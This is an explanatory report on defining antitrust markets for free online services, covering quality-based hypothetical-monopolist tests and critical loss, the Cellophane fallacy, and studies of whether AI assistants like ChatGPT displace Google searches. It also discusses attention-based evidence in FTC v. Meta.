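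The alternative is to have the monopolist save money by lowering quality. Let m now be the profit on each query in cents, and s the amount the company saves per query by providing a worse service. It earned m on each query before, and it now earns m + s on the queries that remain. It breaks even when

(m + s)(1 − L) = m, which gives L = s / (m + s).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a monopolist of search engines earns 2 cents a query and can save 0.1 cent a query by updating its index less often. The critical loss is 0.1 / 2.1, or 4.8%. With a billion queries a day, the monopolist made $20 million a day before the cut. It can lose almost 48 million queries a day before its profit falls below that level.

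This only works if the monopolist saves money on each query. Much of the cost of a good search engine is fixed, because the company has to pay its ranking engineers whether it receives a million queries or a billion. If the monopolist dismisses some of them, it saves the same amount however many users leave, so the critical loss is that saving divided by the old profit. Saving $1 million a day on a daily profit of $20 million gives a critical loss of 5%.

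The diversion calculation works as before. If each search engine has chosen its most profitable level of quality, the aggregate diversion ratio has to exceed s / (m + s), or 4.8% here. This again assumes similar products, and also assumes that each company makes a comparable cut in quality and saves the same amount.

In this version, s measures what the monopolist gains and is a poor guide to what users lose. A company might save 0.1 cent through a change that nobody notices or through one that ruins results for breaking news. When a price rises by five cents, the seller's gain equals the buyer's loss, but for a quality cut the economist has to find out separately how users would react.

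Besides saving the provider money, worse results can increase queries and revenue for a while, because someone who doesn't find an answer may search again or click on an advertisement instead. An analyst who counted queries could therefore mistake repeated searches by frustrated users for loyalty.

### How the European Commission uses lower quality

The European Commission calls its quality-based version of the test the SSNDQ test, for a small but significant and non-transitory decrease in quality. It used the test in *Google Android* to decide whether app stores for Android phones formed a market. It considered whether, if the quality of Android's app stores declined slightly, phone makers, users and app developers would switch to app stores for other operating systems that phone makers could license.

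The Commission did not have to say how large the decline in quality was. When Google challenged the decision, the General Court held in 2022 that a precise measure of lower quality "cannot be a prerequisite" for the test. The decline only has to be small but significant and lasting.

The Commission generally uses a small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality (SSNDQ) to organise evidence about switching, and doesn't usually estimate whether the decrease would be profitable. That makes the test workable for free products, but leaves it without a threshold for how much switching puts two products in the same market. If 6% of users would leave Google for ChatGPT, the two are in the same market when the critical loss (the share of users Google can lose before the decrease becomes unprofitable) is 4.8%, but not when it is 7.7%. Without an estimate of the critical loss, the Commission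 has to judge whether 6% is enough to put them in the same market.

### Choosing what to make worse

An investigator of a free service can make several things worse, including some that do have a price.

| What the monopolist changes | Unit of measurement | Whose reaction it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of results or answers | None agreed | Free users |
| Amount of advertising | Advertisements per page or conversation | Free users |
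| Collection of personal data | None agreed | Free users who notice |
| Price of advertising | Dollars per click or view | Advertisers |
| Price of a paid plan | Dollars per month | Subscribers |

Each option is hard to apply to AI assistants. The quality of an answer depends on how accurate, fast, detailed and current it is. Engineers can measure some of these but have no agreed way to combine them. If an assistant became 10% faster and made 2% more mistakes, a programmer and a person with a medical question might disagree about whether it had improved.

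Users also have difficulty judging accuracy because they often don't know the answers to the questions they ask. If an assistant starts making slightly more mistakes and users don't notice, they won't leave. The test would then suggest that the assistant is a market by itself, even though its users might have switched if they had known about the mistakes.

Message limits may be the most practical option for a quality test, because a company can count them and users can see them. An economist could estimate how many people would leave if every free plan allowed 5% fewer messages a day. But the cut would affect only people who reach the limit, who are probably the heaviest users. Someone who asks ChatGPT two questions a day instead of searching Google twice wouldn't notice it.

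Personalised answers make an average measure of quality less useful. Two people can type the same words and get different replies because the assistant has information from their earlier conversations, so there is no single level of quality to lower by 5%. A company could also keep its service good for people who are likely to leave and let it deteriorate for everyone else.

Under US and EU guidance, a group of customers targeted for different treatment can be a market if the company can identify them and they can't get the better terms through someone else. The European Commission also requires the difference in treatment to last. A search engine or assistant may well meet these conditions, since it can respond differently to a request for legal advice and a request for a poem, and nobody can easily resell a personalised answer. The test might therefore produce many small markets, divided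 by type of user or question, instead of the single market the investigator expected.

Subsidies create another problem for the test, because any free assistant that loses money on each answer, even a tiny one, would pass as a market of its own. Suppose each answer costs the company 1 cent and brings in 0.4 cent from advertising, so the profit per answer, m, is −0.6 cent. These figures are invented, but some services do lose money on free users. If the company saves 0.1 cent per answer by making answers worse, it comes out ahead however many users leave, because it was losing money on all of them.

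That result is wrong because m leaves out future income. The company accepts a loss today because it expects some users to subscribe or see more advertisements later. An economist should include the value of that income in m, but would have to get it from the company's own forecasts. An optimistic forecast raises m, which lowers the critical loss and widens the market.

Assistants are improving so quickly that it is hard to choose a starting level of quality for the test. Suppose that competition would make an assistant 20% more accurate next year, while a monopolist would make it only 15% more accurate. Users would be worse off than under competition, but they would still see the product improve, so few would have a reason to switch.

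When terms are likely to change, the US guidelines allow the agencies to use expected future terms as the benchmark. The European Commission can also consider likely changes in a fast-moving industry, but it needs reliable evidence and can't just assume that a trend will continue. In either case, the economist has to hold the terms of products outside the candidate market constant, even though rivals' assistants and search engines rarely stay the same for long.

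More advertising is easier to count than lower quality, and it can stand in for a price increase because it takes more of users' attention. But the free versions of Claude and the Gemini app show no advertisements, so there is no baseline for a 5% increase. Data collection is another possible measure, but most users don't know how much an assistant stores about them, so they can't react to a 5% increase, and some may prefer an assistant that remembers more.

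Applying the test to advertisers avoids the zero-price problem, and Google's experiments with text ad prices are good evidence about the advertising side of its business. They don't show where users would go, because an advertiser that leaves Google may move to Amazon while the people it wanted to reach move to ChatGPT.

Paid plans look more promising, since ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro both cost $20 a month and a 5% increase would be $1. If the margin were 50% (another invented figure), the critical loss would be 9.1%. But many subscribers who cancelled would go back to the free version of the same assistant, so the company would lose their fees but keep them as users.

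Subscribers are also unusual. A person who pays $20 a month may be writing software or long documents, for which Google Search is a poor substitute. The test could correctly put paid assistants in a separate market while free assistants and search engines compete for ordinary questions.

### The Cellophane fallacy

All these versions share another problem when the company under investigation may already be dominant. In 1956, the US Supreme Court decided a monopoly case against the chemical company du Pont, which made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. The Court found that customers would switch to other wrapping materials, such as waxed paper and foil, if cellophane became more expensive, so it counted all flexible wrapping as one market. Cellophane made up less than a fifth of that market, and du Pont won.

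Economists have criticised this reasoning ever since. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would drive away too many customers. At that price, even poor substitutes look attractive. A court that tests for substitutes there will see customers about to leave and conclude that the company faces strong competition, even though monopoly pricing is the reason they are about to leave. The European Commission points out that the test, applied at the current price, will always make a single profit-maximising company's product look too narrow to be a market.

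The usual remedy is to start from the price that would exist with more competition. The U.S. Department of Justice accepts this approach when it assesses whether a merging company is already dominant. The European Commission may do the same or rely on other evidence. The problem rarely arises in ordinary merger cases, because the question there is whether the merger would make things worse than they are now.

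The same mistake can arise with quality on a free service. Google may already have shown as many ads on the results page, and spent as little on improving the results, as its users would tolerate. If so, a small further decline might send many of them to ChatGPT. A court could then include ChatGPT in the market and calculate a lower share for Google, even though users were ready to leave only because Google had faced too little competition.

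There is some reason to think search quality is below the competitive level. According to the US Department of Justice, Judge Mehta found no evidence that competition for default placement had led search engines to improve their quality. He also found that Google's contracts allowed it to charge text advertisers more than a competitive price and give them a worse product. Google has not challenged the advertising findings. They make it harder to assume that Google was under pressure to keep its search results as good as possible, though they aren't direct evidence about those results.

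Google replies that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best. It may have been the best available, but its rivals were weak. The relevant comparison is with the version Google would have offered if Bing had been strong enough to take its users, and nobody has seen that version.

The cellophane fallacy makes markets look too wide, so if search engines fail the test at today's quality, the result may be misleading. A pass is more reliable, because users who would tolerate another decline in quality now would probably have tolerated one from a better starting point too.

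For assistants, the test can define the market too narrowly. A company that spends heavily to attract users may offer a better free service than it can afford to maintain. Its users would stay after a small decline in quality because the service would still be unusually good for a free one. An economist who tested from that subsidized level of quality could conclude that assistants have no close substitutes, even though users might switch once the subsidies ended.

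### Google's 2020 quality study

The closest thing to a real quality test of search is a 2020 Google study of what would happen if the company made its search results significantly worse. Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue.

In his 2024 opinion, Judge Mehta defined the market using the *Brown Shoe* indicia and used this study only as evidence that Google had monopoly power within it. He reasoned that a company that can lower its quality without worrying about losing users is like one that can raise its prices whenever it wants.

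If the result is right, it goes further than the hypothetical-monopolist test requires. If Google could lower its quality without losing revenue while competing with Bing and DuckDuckGo, a hypothetical monopolist that owned every search engine could do so with even less risk. On a literal reading, Google Search would be a market by itself, though none of the plaintiffs argued for that.

The result also appears to avoid the Cellophane fallacy, because it suggests that Google could have lowered its quality further. But a company that can save money without losing revenue would normally do so, and it is unclear why Google hadn't. Perhaps it wanted to protect its reputation or discourage new rivals, or perhaps the study did not measure all of the harm.

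It could have done so in at least two ways. First, revenue is an imperfect measure of user satisfaction, since people may search again when the first results are bad. Second, users can take a long time to break a habit, especially when the search engine is the default on their phone. If the study followed them for only weeks or months, it could have missed people who would have left over several years. People in a temporary experiment also don't hear from friends or journalists that Google has become worse, as they might during the lasting decline that an SSNDQ assumes.

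The study is still good evidence of Google's power in 2020, particularly when considered with Google's text advertising prices. It provides no evidence about AI assistants because ChatGPT did not exist yet. Google could repeat the study today and record how many dissatisfied users move to an assistant. Those results would be more useful than most of the evidence at the original trial.

The same limit applies to a 2021 remark by Google's chief economist, which the US Department of Justice quotes in its brief: "if Google were to disappear, people would just switch to Bing." The European Commission warns that people may react differently to losing a product altogether than to a small decline in its quality. Someone who would need a new search engine if Google vanished might respond to slightly worse results by taking only a few questions elsewhere.

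The D.C. Circuit may never need to examine the 2020 study. Google disputes the general search market on appeal, but it does not dispute that it has monopoly power if the court upholds that market.

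## Measuring how much search AI assistants replace

The hypothetical-monopolist test requires estimating where people would take their queries if search results got slightly worse. The diversion ratio from Google to ChatGPT is the share of Google's lost queries that would go to ChatGPT.

Most researchers have measured displacement, meaning how many fewer searches people make once they start using an assistant. This is easier to measure than diversion because researchers can do it with browsing records and don't have to interfere with Google. The two measures can be very different.

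### Why displacement and diversion differ

Suppose a woman makes 40 Google searches a week. She starts asking ChatGPT 10 of those questions instead, so her Google searches fall by 25%. The 30 she still makes are mostly for particular websites and nearby shops, for which ChatGPT is less useful to her. If Google then gets worse, she moves two of them to Bing and none to ChatGPT, so diversion from Google to ChatGPT is zero even though ChatGPT has already displaced a quarter of her searches.

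One user relies on ChatGPT only to draft letters and searches Google as often as he ever did. If Google got worse, he would make four fewer Google searches a week and take three of those questions to ChatGPT, which he already has open. ChatGPT has therefore displaced none of his Google searches so far, but his diversion ratio from Google to ChatGPT is 75%.

The two measures also start from different products. An adoption study measures how a person's searches change when their access to an assistant changes, while the hypothetical-monopolist test measures how their use of other products changes when the quality of search changes. An adoption study therefore comes closer to showing where ChatGPT's users would go without it. That would be more useful in a case about a dominant assistant than in one about Google.

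### Searches after people adopt an assistant

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published the most recent large study of displacement. They used records from desktop computers in US homes, collected by the measurement company Comscore between October 2024 and July 2025. The panel contains 45,386 households, but the main result comes from the 1,008 that adopted ChatGPT during the study. The study dates adoption to the first week in a run of at least three consecutive weeks in which a household had a ChatGPT session.

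Before adopting an AI assistant, these households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In the first four weeks afterwards, they made about nine more a week than expected. By weeks 20 to 30, they made almost 14 fewer than expected, a drop of 39%, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The estimate rests mainly on the 366 households that adopted before 5 February 2025, because the records end in July.

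The "expected" level comes from households that had not yet adopted ChatGPT but later did. Shi and colleagues left out people who never adopted it, since their search habits may differ in other ways. The comparison accounts for holidays and other events that affect everyone, but not for households choosing when to adopt. Someone who starts looking for a job in March may use both Google and ChatGPT more, then use both less after finding work. Her Google searches would rise and fall even if ChatGPT had replaced none of them.

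The early rise in searches is consistent with selection, but the later fall is less so, because searches ended up far below where they started. Selection could explain this if the busy period began before the baseline week, though the earlier weeks show no clear sign of that.

The records also leave out phones, so a household that moved its searches from a laptop to a phone would seem to have stopped searching. Questions typed into ChatGPT's phone app are missing too.

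An older study, *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller drop. It followed 2,041 Comscore panelists who adopted an assistant between December 2022 and December 2023. Their searches showed no statistically detectable change for roughly the first five months, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but from about 20 weeks after adoption they were more than 20% below the earlier level. Assistants at that time mostly could not search the web, so the drop came from questions that a model could answer from its training data.

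Padilla and colleagues tried to rule out a general decline in computer use by checking visits to email, shopping and news sites, and found no significant change. But the check is weak from week 20 onwards, the period that matters most. The estimated fall in visits for those weeks is larger than the original average, and the margin of error is so wide that desktop use could have declined a lot or not at all.

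In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,394 people who adopted an assistant between August 2023 and January 2024, but followed them for only 12 weeks after adoption. They found a short-lived rise in searches, followed by estimates too noisy to interpret. These results are compatible with the other two studies, because Shi and colleagues also found a rise at first, and Padilla and colleagues found no clear fall until later.

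Gholami and colleagues also found that people search more in weeks when they use assistants more. But *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) shows that, among people who used ChatGPT in eight consecutive weeks, searches fell as ChatGPT use rose. Neither pattern is strong evidence about whether assistants replace search, because a busy week can increase use of both and a growing habit can shift use from one to the other.

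### What happened when ChatGPT Search opened to everyone

Shi and colleagues avoided part of the selection problem by using a date OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when it opened its web search feature, ChatGPT Search, to people without an account. They compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. Both groups had already started using an assistant, so the decision to try one should not explain a difference between them.

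The average change in searches was zero, give or take nearly four searches a week. This is weaker evidence against substitution than it sounds, because recorded ChatGPT use rose by only 0.117 sessions a week, or about one extra session every two months. An increase that small would probably not replace many searches. The Gemini households could also have been replacing searches with Gemini, and they stayed in the comparison group even if they later took up ChatGPT. If both groups gave up searches at the same rate, the study would show no effect.

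The average also combines different responses from lighter and heavier searchers. Among households that had made no more than about 18.5 searches a week, searches fell by 3.71 a week, or 35.8%. A second statistical method gave a fall of 2.81. Among heavier searchers, the estimate was a rise of 2.88, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Light searchers' recorded ChatGPT use rose by 0.109 sessions a week, which means they made 34 fewer searches for each extra session. One conversation can replace several searches, but hardly that many. The most likely explanation is that the records miss most ChatGPT use by people without accounts. Only 348 households in the panel had a recorded conversation without an account over the whole ten months, yet 936 sent or began to send a message without one in July alone. Alternatively, something besides ChatGPT may have reduced the searches.

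Shi and colleagues call their statistical inference exploratory because they chose the method and the split between light and heavy searchers after comparing alternatives. The fall among light searchers is a good reason to expect some substitution, but the 35.8% figure is unsuitable for a market test.

Households that adopted ChatGPT after 5 February cut their searches sooner than earlier adopters, perhaps because all of them could use ChatGPT's web search. The gap averaged about 13 searches a week over weeks 0 to 19. When the researchers limited the later group to the 54 households they could observe through week 19, the gap fell to 7.5, which could be due to chance.

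### Using search and an assistant together

Some researchers look instead at the order in which people use assistants and search. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, studied a panel in the United States and Great Britain in February 2026. For the average user, 46% of browsing sessions that included an assistant also included a search, while 34% included no other web activity. People more often visited websites before using an assistant than afterward.

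Iannelli and Ai, who work at Scrunch AI and do not disclose the size of their panel, do not say whether assistants reduce the number of searches. They point out that people turn to assistants during bursts of online activity. In a related test on the same panel, researchers looked at equally busy moments when nothing in particular had happened and found much of the same apparent rise in searches afterwards. A rise in searches around the time someone uses an assistant is therefore poor evidence that one causes the other.

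Gholami and colleagues report a figure that looks more like diversion. They recorded the browsing of 308 Chrome users from May 2025 and examined sessions in which a person moved between search and an assistant and did not go back. Of these one-way moves, 60% were from search to the assistant. But someone may move to ChatGPT because Google failed to answer a question, or because Google found a long article that the person wants summarised. Only the first is substitution, and the two look the same in a record of page visits.

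### Paying people to leave Google

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment, which comes closer to what the market test needs. In spring 2024 they recruited US desktop users from an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96% mostly used Google.

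The researchers randomly assigned people to different offers. One group had to choose a default search engine and got instructions on how to change it. Others could earn money by making Bing their default for two weeks and using it for at least 90% of their searches.

| Offer to Google users | Bing's share of their searches |
| --- | --- |
| A free choice of default | 1.9% |
| $1 to use Bing for two weeks | 31% |
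| $10 to use Bing for two weeks | 64% |
| $25 to use Bing for two weeks | 74% |

The payments work a little like a price rise on Google, since anyone who stays with Google gives up the money. Participants made about 11 searches a day, so $1 over two weeks comes to roughly two-thirds of a cent per search, which was enough to move nearly a third of their searches. Unlike charging for a free service, the method doesn't require anyone to enter a payment card. The result probably overstates how sensitive ordinary users are, since people who answer surveys for money may care more than most about a dollar.

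Many people stayed with Bing after the payments stopped. When the two weeks ended, the researchers asked participants to choose again, and 33% of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing. Most of those who stayed and answered a later survey said Bing was better than they had expected. Another group received $10 to switch for only two days, and two months later 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Some preferred it, while others had forgotten to change back or had not bothered to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine.

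Any estimate of diversion has to account for people who have not tried an alternative and may underrate it, and for people who are not paying attention and won't react to slightly worse results. A two-week experiment would miss much of the switching that might follow a lasting decline in quality.

The experiment also tested the effect of search quality directly. For about half of the people in the $10 group, the browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page without telling them. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and people rated Bing lower, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

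The small response is consistent with Google's own 2020 study, which found that worse results would not have reduced its search revenue. If anything, these participants had more reason to leave than a typical Google user does, because they could return to a search engine most of them already preferred. But the researchers worsened Bing's results, not Google's, and they did not measure assistant use. If someone gave up on Bing and asked ChatGPT, the data did not include that search.

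Matthew Gentzkow, one of the study's five researchers, has consulted for Google in litigation. Three of the other four used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied Bing data for a separate part of the study.

### An equivalent experiment for assistants

A similar experiment for assistants would start with people who mainly use Google and can also use ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants. The researchers would slightly worsen Google's results for a random half of these people and leave the other half's results unchanged. They would record how much each group used every alternative, on phones as well as computers. The diversion ratio to ChatGPT would be the extra ChatGPT use in the group with worse results divided by the searches that group no longer made on Google. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that rearranged Google results and measured how clicks changed,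 so altering the results is technically possible.

The researchers would have to decide what counts as one use. Suppose people make three fewer Google searches and have one more ChatGPT conversation. Counting each search and each conversation as one use gives a diversion ratio of 33%, although the conversation may have replaced all three searches. Counting tasks, such as choosing a hotel, would be better, but the researchers would need to read people's queries and conversations, which raises privacy problems.

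The experiment would also have to be large. People in the panel that Padilla and colleagues studied made an average of 17.7 Google searches a week, with a standard deviation of 41.2. Given that much variation, a simple comparison of one week's searches would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall. Adjusting for how much each person searched beforehand would reduce that number considerably, but finding out where the lost searches went would increase it again.

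Google could easily run the first half of this experiment on its own users, but it cannot see what they do in ChatGPT. OpenAI can see what people do in ChatGPT but not what they search for on Google. A court or regulator could combine records from both companies, or outside researchers could recruit a very large panel.

A second experiment could pay people to use Google less, without telling them what to use in its place. This would be easier, because a payment of $1 or $5 has a much clearer effect than a small change in quality. It would show which alternative people think is best, though perhaps not where they would go after a bad answer about, say, train times.

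A cheaper method would be to survey people about where they would take their last five searches if Google's results became less reliable. But Allcott and colleagues found that people's opinion of Bing improved once they had used it, which suggests that people's answers about an unfamiliar product don't reliably predict their behaviour. Surveys are more useful for people who already use both search and an assistant.

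### Different substitutes for different queries

These studies are harder to interpret because people use search for different purposes, and assistants seem to replace some kinds of query much more than others.

Padilla and colleagues found no fall in navigational searches consisting only of a website's name, even though total searches fell by a fifth. The assistants they studied did not provide links, so the result may be out of date. More recently, Shi and colleagues found that users visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, which suggests that people still mostly use Google when they want to reach another website.

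Assistants more easily replace searches for facts and explanations. Padilla and colleagues found a clear fall in informational searches, including those phrased as questions. Gholami and colleagues classified about two-thirds of assistant conversations as informational, but only 4% of those were simple questions of fact. About 60% asked for an explanation and 24% for a summary. An assistant may therefore be a closer substitute for a search such as "how do mortgages work" than for one such as "capital of Peru", which Google can answer just as quickly.

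The evidence on shopping is thin. In their main estimate, Shi and colleagues found that visits from search engines to consumer brands' websites fell by about 27% after ChatGPT Search opened to everyone. Their second method gave a fall of only 10%, which was too uncertain to rule out no change. Visits to marketplaces such as Amazon did not clearly change with either method. Gholami and colleagues classified only about 3% of assistant conversations as completing a transaction.

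About a third of the conversations that Gholami and colleagues studied involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. Many of these open-ended tasks would never have been searches. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a wedding speech might once have searched for examples, written it alone or asked a friend. People can therefore use assistants heavily for such tasks with very little diversion from search.

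An average across these queries can be misleading. Suppose a search engine that handles 1,000 queries loses 60 of them after its results get worse.

| Kind of query | Before | Lost | Lost to assistants | Diversion to assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a website | 200 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Facts and explanations | 450 | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| Shopping | 200 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Open-ended tasks | 150 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
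| All queries | 1,000 | 60 | 32 | 53% |

The average of 53% does not describe any of the four groups, and it is a poor guide to lost revenue. If the search engine earns nearly all its revenue from shopping queries, assistants take only a small part of the business it loses, and Amazon may be the more serious threat.

Padilla and colleagues found no significant fall in the number of search advertisements people saw after adopting an assistant, even though they searched much less. This is some evidence that assistants mostly replace unprofitable queries. A search monopolist that lost only those queries would have little financial reason to keep its results good, at least until the same users began taking their shopping queries elsewhere too. Economists comparing diversion with critical loss should therefore weight queries by profit as well as count them.

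### When users move to Google's own assistant

When somebody leaves Google's ordinary results for ChatGPT, Google loses the user, at least for that question, but it keeps a user who opens the Gemini app instead. If the person clicks on AI Mode, it is debatable whether any search has been lost.

Suppose 100 queries leave Google's ordinary results, again with invented figures. ChatGPT gets 30, the Gemini app 20 and AI Mode 10. Another 25 go to Bing and other search engines, and 15 go to other websites or nowhere. Diversion to assistants is 60%. If AI Mode counts as part of Google's search, 90 queries have left, and assistants get 56% of them. ChatGPT, the only one of these assistants that Google does not own, gets 33% of the 90.

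These percentages measure different things. The 20 queries that go to Gemini are evidence that people find an assistant a reasonable substitute for a search engine, whoever owns it. But they put little competitive pressure on Google, which owns Gemini. The 60% figure includes these queries, so it overstates how much ChatGPT constrains Google.

The studies of displacement don't separate these effects well. Shi and colleagues use Gemini households as their comparison group, so they cannot measure how much search Gemini replaces. They also count a Google results page as a conventional search even if an AI Overview at the top answers the question. Iannelli and Ai leave out AI Overviews and AI Mode because people use them on the same page as the search.

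Other researchers have studied Google's AI features directly, but mainly to measure their effect on websites. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a field experiment on AI Overviews. According to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% in that experiment. The people who no longer clicked stayed on Google and stopped at its answer instead of going on to someone else's website.

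Zhang and colleagues compared Reddit communities that AI Overviews could cite with adult communities that Google's rules excluded. After AI Overviews expanded to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the first group rose by 12% relative to the second. The gain was more than twice as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those built around facts. That advantage largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, probably because people could ask follow-up questions without leaving Google.

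The Reddit study measures comments, not searches, so it cannot provide a diversion ratio. But it suggests that the design of a results page affects where people go next. If Google made its ordinary results worse and placed a large AI Mode button above them, many dissatisfied users would probably press it. A diversion ratio measured before that change would overstate how many of those users would switch to ChatGPT.

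### A checklist for a diversion estimate

1. Find out what changed. If researchers gave people an assistant and counted searches, they measured displacement. For a case about Google, they need to make Google worse or more costly to use.
2. Check who decided when it changed. Random assignment is best, and a date set by a company is usually better than one chosen by each user.
3. Look at what the comparison group was doing. If its members were also replacing searches with an assistant, the estimate will be too low.
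4. Check the length of the study. Twelve weeks was too short to show the fall that appeared after about 20 weeks in other data.
5. List the devices and products that the records cover. A study without phones can mistake a change of device for a change of product.
6. Convert searches and conversations into a common unit, or at least show how the result changes if one conversation replaces two or three searches.
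7. Ask for separate results by kind of query and by how much people search, and then weight the queries by profit.
8. Separate the company's own assistants from its rivals' assistants, and state whether AI Mode counts as search.
9. Read the margin of error and find out when the researchers chose their method. Allcott and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.
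10. Check the date of the data against the products people use now. An estimate from 2023 describes assistants that mostly could not search the web.

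## Using attention and query counts as market shares

A good diversion experiment takes months and may need help from companies that have little reason to give it. Usage counts are much easier to get, because OpenAI and Google announce them and measurement firms sell them. An attention metric uses counts of time, visits or queries, instead of revenue, to measure each competitor's size.

Measuring market share by attention is appealing for free services. If users provide their time and personal data instead of money, a company's share of that time may indicate market power that its revenue does not. ChatGPT, for example, had a zero share of advertising revenue for its first three years.

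### Attention as a form of payment

In *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (2015), law professor John Newman argues that competition law should apply to free services as it does to sales, because users trade their attention and personal information for them.

The economist David Evans used the same idea differently in *Attention Rivalry among Online Platforms* (2013). He argued that platforms with quite different features compete to attract attention and sell it to advertisers, so a market drawn around one feature, such as social networking, may leave out real rivals. Including those rivals tends to make each free service look small, whereas Newman's argument brings such services within reach of the law.

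Time differs from a money price, though. A buyer always prefers to pay fewer dollars for the same thing, but an hour on TikTok is both something the user gives up and part of what the user wants. If people start spending more time on an app, it may have become more enjoyable or slower to use.

In *Attention Oligopoly* (2022), economists Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti conclude that judging a merger by total usage alone can be badly misleading. Suppose platforms A and B each have half of all users' time, and a new shoe brand wants to reach customers. If everybody uses both platforms, the brand can reach anyone through either one, and a merger would remove its alternative. If half the population uses only A and the other half only B, each platform already controls access to its own users, so a merger changes much less, even though the shares of total time are the same.

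### Raising the advertising load instead of the price

Columbia law professor Tim Wu proposed in *Blind Spot* (2019) to adapt the hypothetical-monopolist test by increasing the amount of advertising instead of the price. Social media companies call this the ad load, the share of posts that are advertisements.

The test can be applied to evidence from *FTC v. Meta*, the US government's case against the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Suppose Facebook raises its ad load by 5%, from 20 advertisements in every 100 posts to 21. If each advertisement earns as much as before and serving users costs almost nothing, Facebook breaks even when 1.05 × (1 − L) = 1, where L is the share of users' time it loses. It can therefore lose up to 4.8%. The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes an experiment in which people who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on Facebook. If users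 respond in proportion, 5% more advertising would reduce their time on Facebook by about 0.35%. Facebook would easily pass the test and count as a market by itself, excluding even Instagram.

This result may be unreliable because the extra advertisements might sell for less and users might take years to leave. The larger problem is that 5% more advertising is not the same as a 5% worse product. If users barely respond, they may have no good alternative, or they may hardly mind the advertisements.

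Meta's experience in Europe points to the second explanation. Regulators there require it to offer versions without advertising, which cost €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. Fewer than 0.01% of users have paid for them. Some of the others may not have wanted to enter a payment card, but a figure that low suggests most people don't mind the advertising much.

### What the FTC alleged against Meta

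Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo both purchases, alleging that the company, now called Meta, had bought rivals to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking". The agency defined this market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. It left out TikTok and YouTube, arguing that people open those for entertainment.

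Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. By then, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. They spent most of the rest watching short videos by strangers, as they would on TikTok.

### The evidence on where users' time goes

Boasberg gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recorded how 6,000 people used their phones for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from their Facebook or Instagram use, and gave the others a fixed payment. The group paid to cut back reduced its use by about two-thirds.

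List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's time before the payments, because the raw shares would favour apps that people already used a lot. A ratio of 2 means the app received twice as much of the freed time as ordinary habits would predict. Without this adjustment, someone who spends 10% of her phone time on YouTube might spend 10% of any spare hour there too, and YouTube would appear to be a replacement for Instagram even if she didn't regard it as one.

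| App that gained time | People paid to leave Facebook | People paid to leave Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

These ratios were awkward for the FTC, because TikTok and YouTube, which it had excluded, did better than Snapchat, which it had included.

Outages gave similar results. When Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, people spent 58% to 72% more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, and 10% to 12% more on Facebook. Facebook use rose by 7% during a 90-minute YouTube outage in 2018.

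India's 2020 ban on TikTok lasted long enough to show more than users' temporary reaction. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same pattern as India before the ban. Nine months later, time on Facebook had risen by more than 60% in India and not at all in the comparison group. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group. Meta also launched Reels, its imitation of TikTok, on Instagram in 2020, so some of the Instagram increase may come from people finding a replacement that hadn't existed when they chose TikTok.

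### From diverted time to a market

Boasberg acknowledged that none of this was a SSNIP test. Bans and outages remove a product instead of making it slightly worse, most of the events were short, and India is a different country. He also accepted that even the closest substitute has to be close enough to stop a monopolist from worsening its terms.

He thought TikTok and YouTube were close enough substitutes because of how much time users shifted and how much Meta spent. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, and accepted lower advertising revenue in the short term because Reels carried fewer ads. A company protected from competition would have had little reason to do that.

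This is persuasive evidence that Meta had serious rivals, but it leaves a gap in the argument. A group of products can be a market even when most of the customers who leave one of them go outside the group, as the critical-loss arithmetic shows. Boasberg had no estimate of how much use the four apps would lose after a small decline in quality, or of how much they could lose before that decline became unprofitable. The FTC could not easily object, because it had offered no empirical evidence of substitution.

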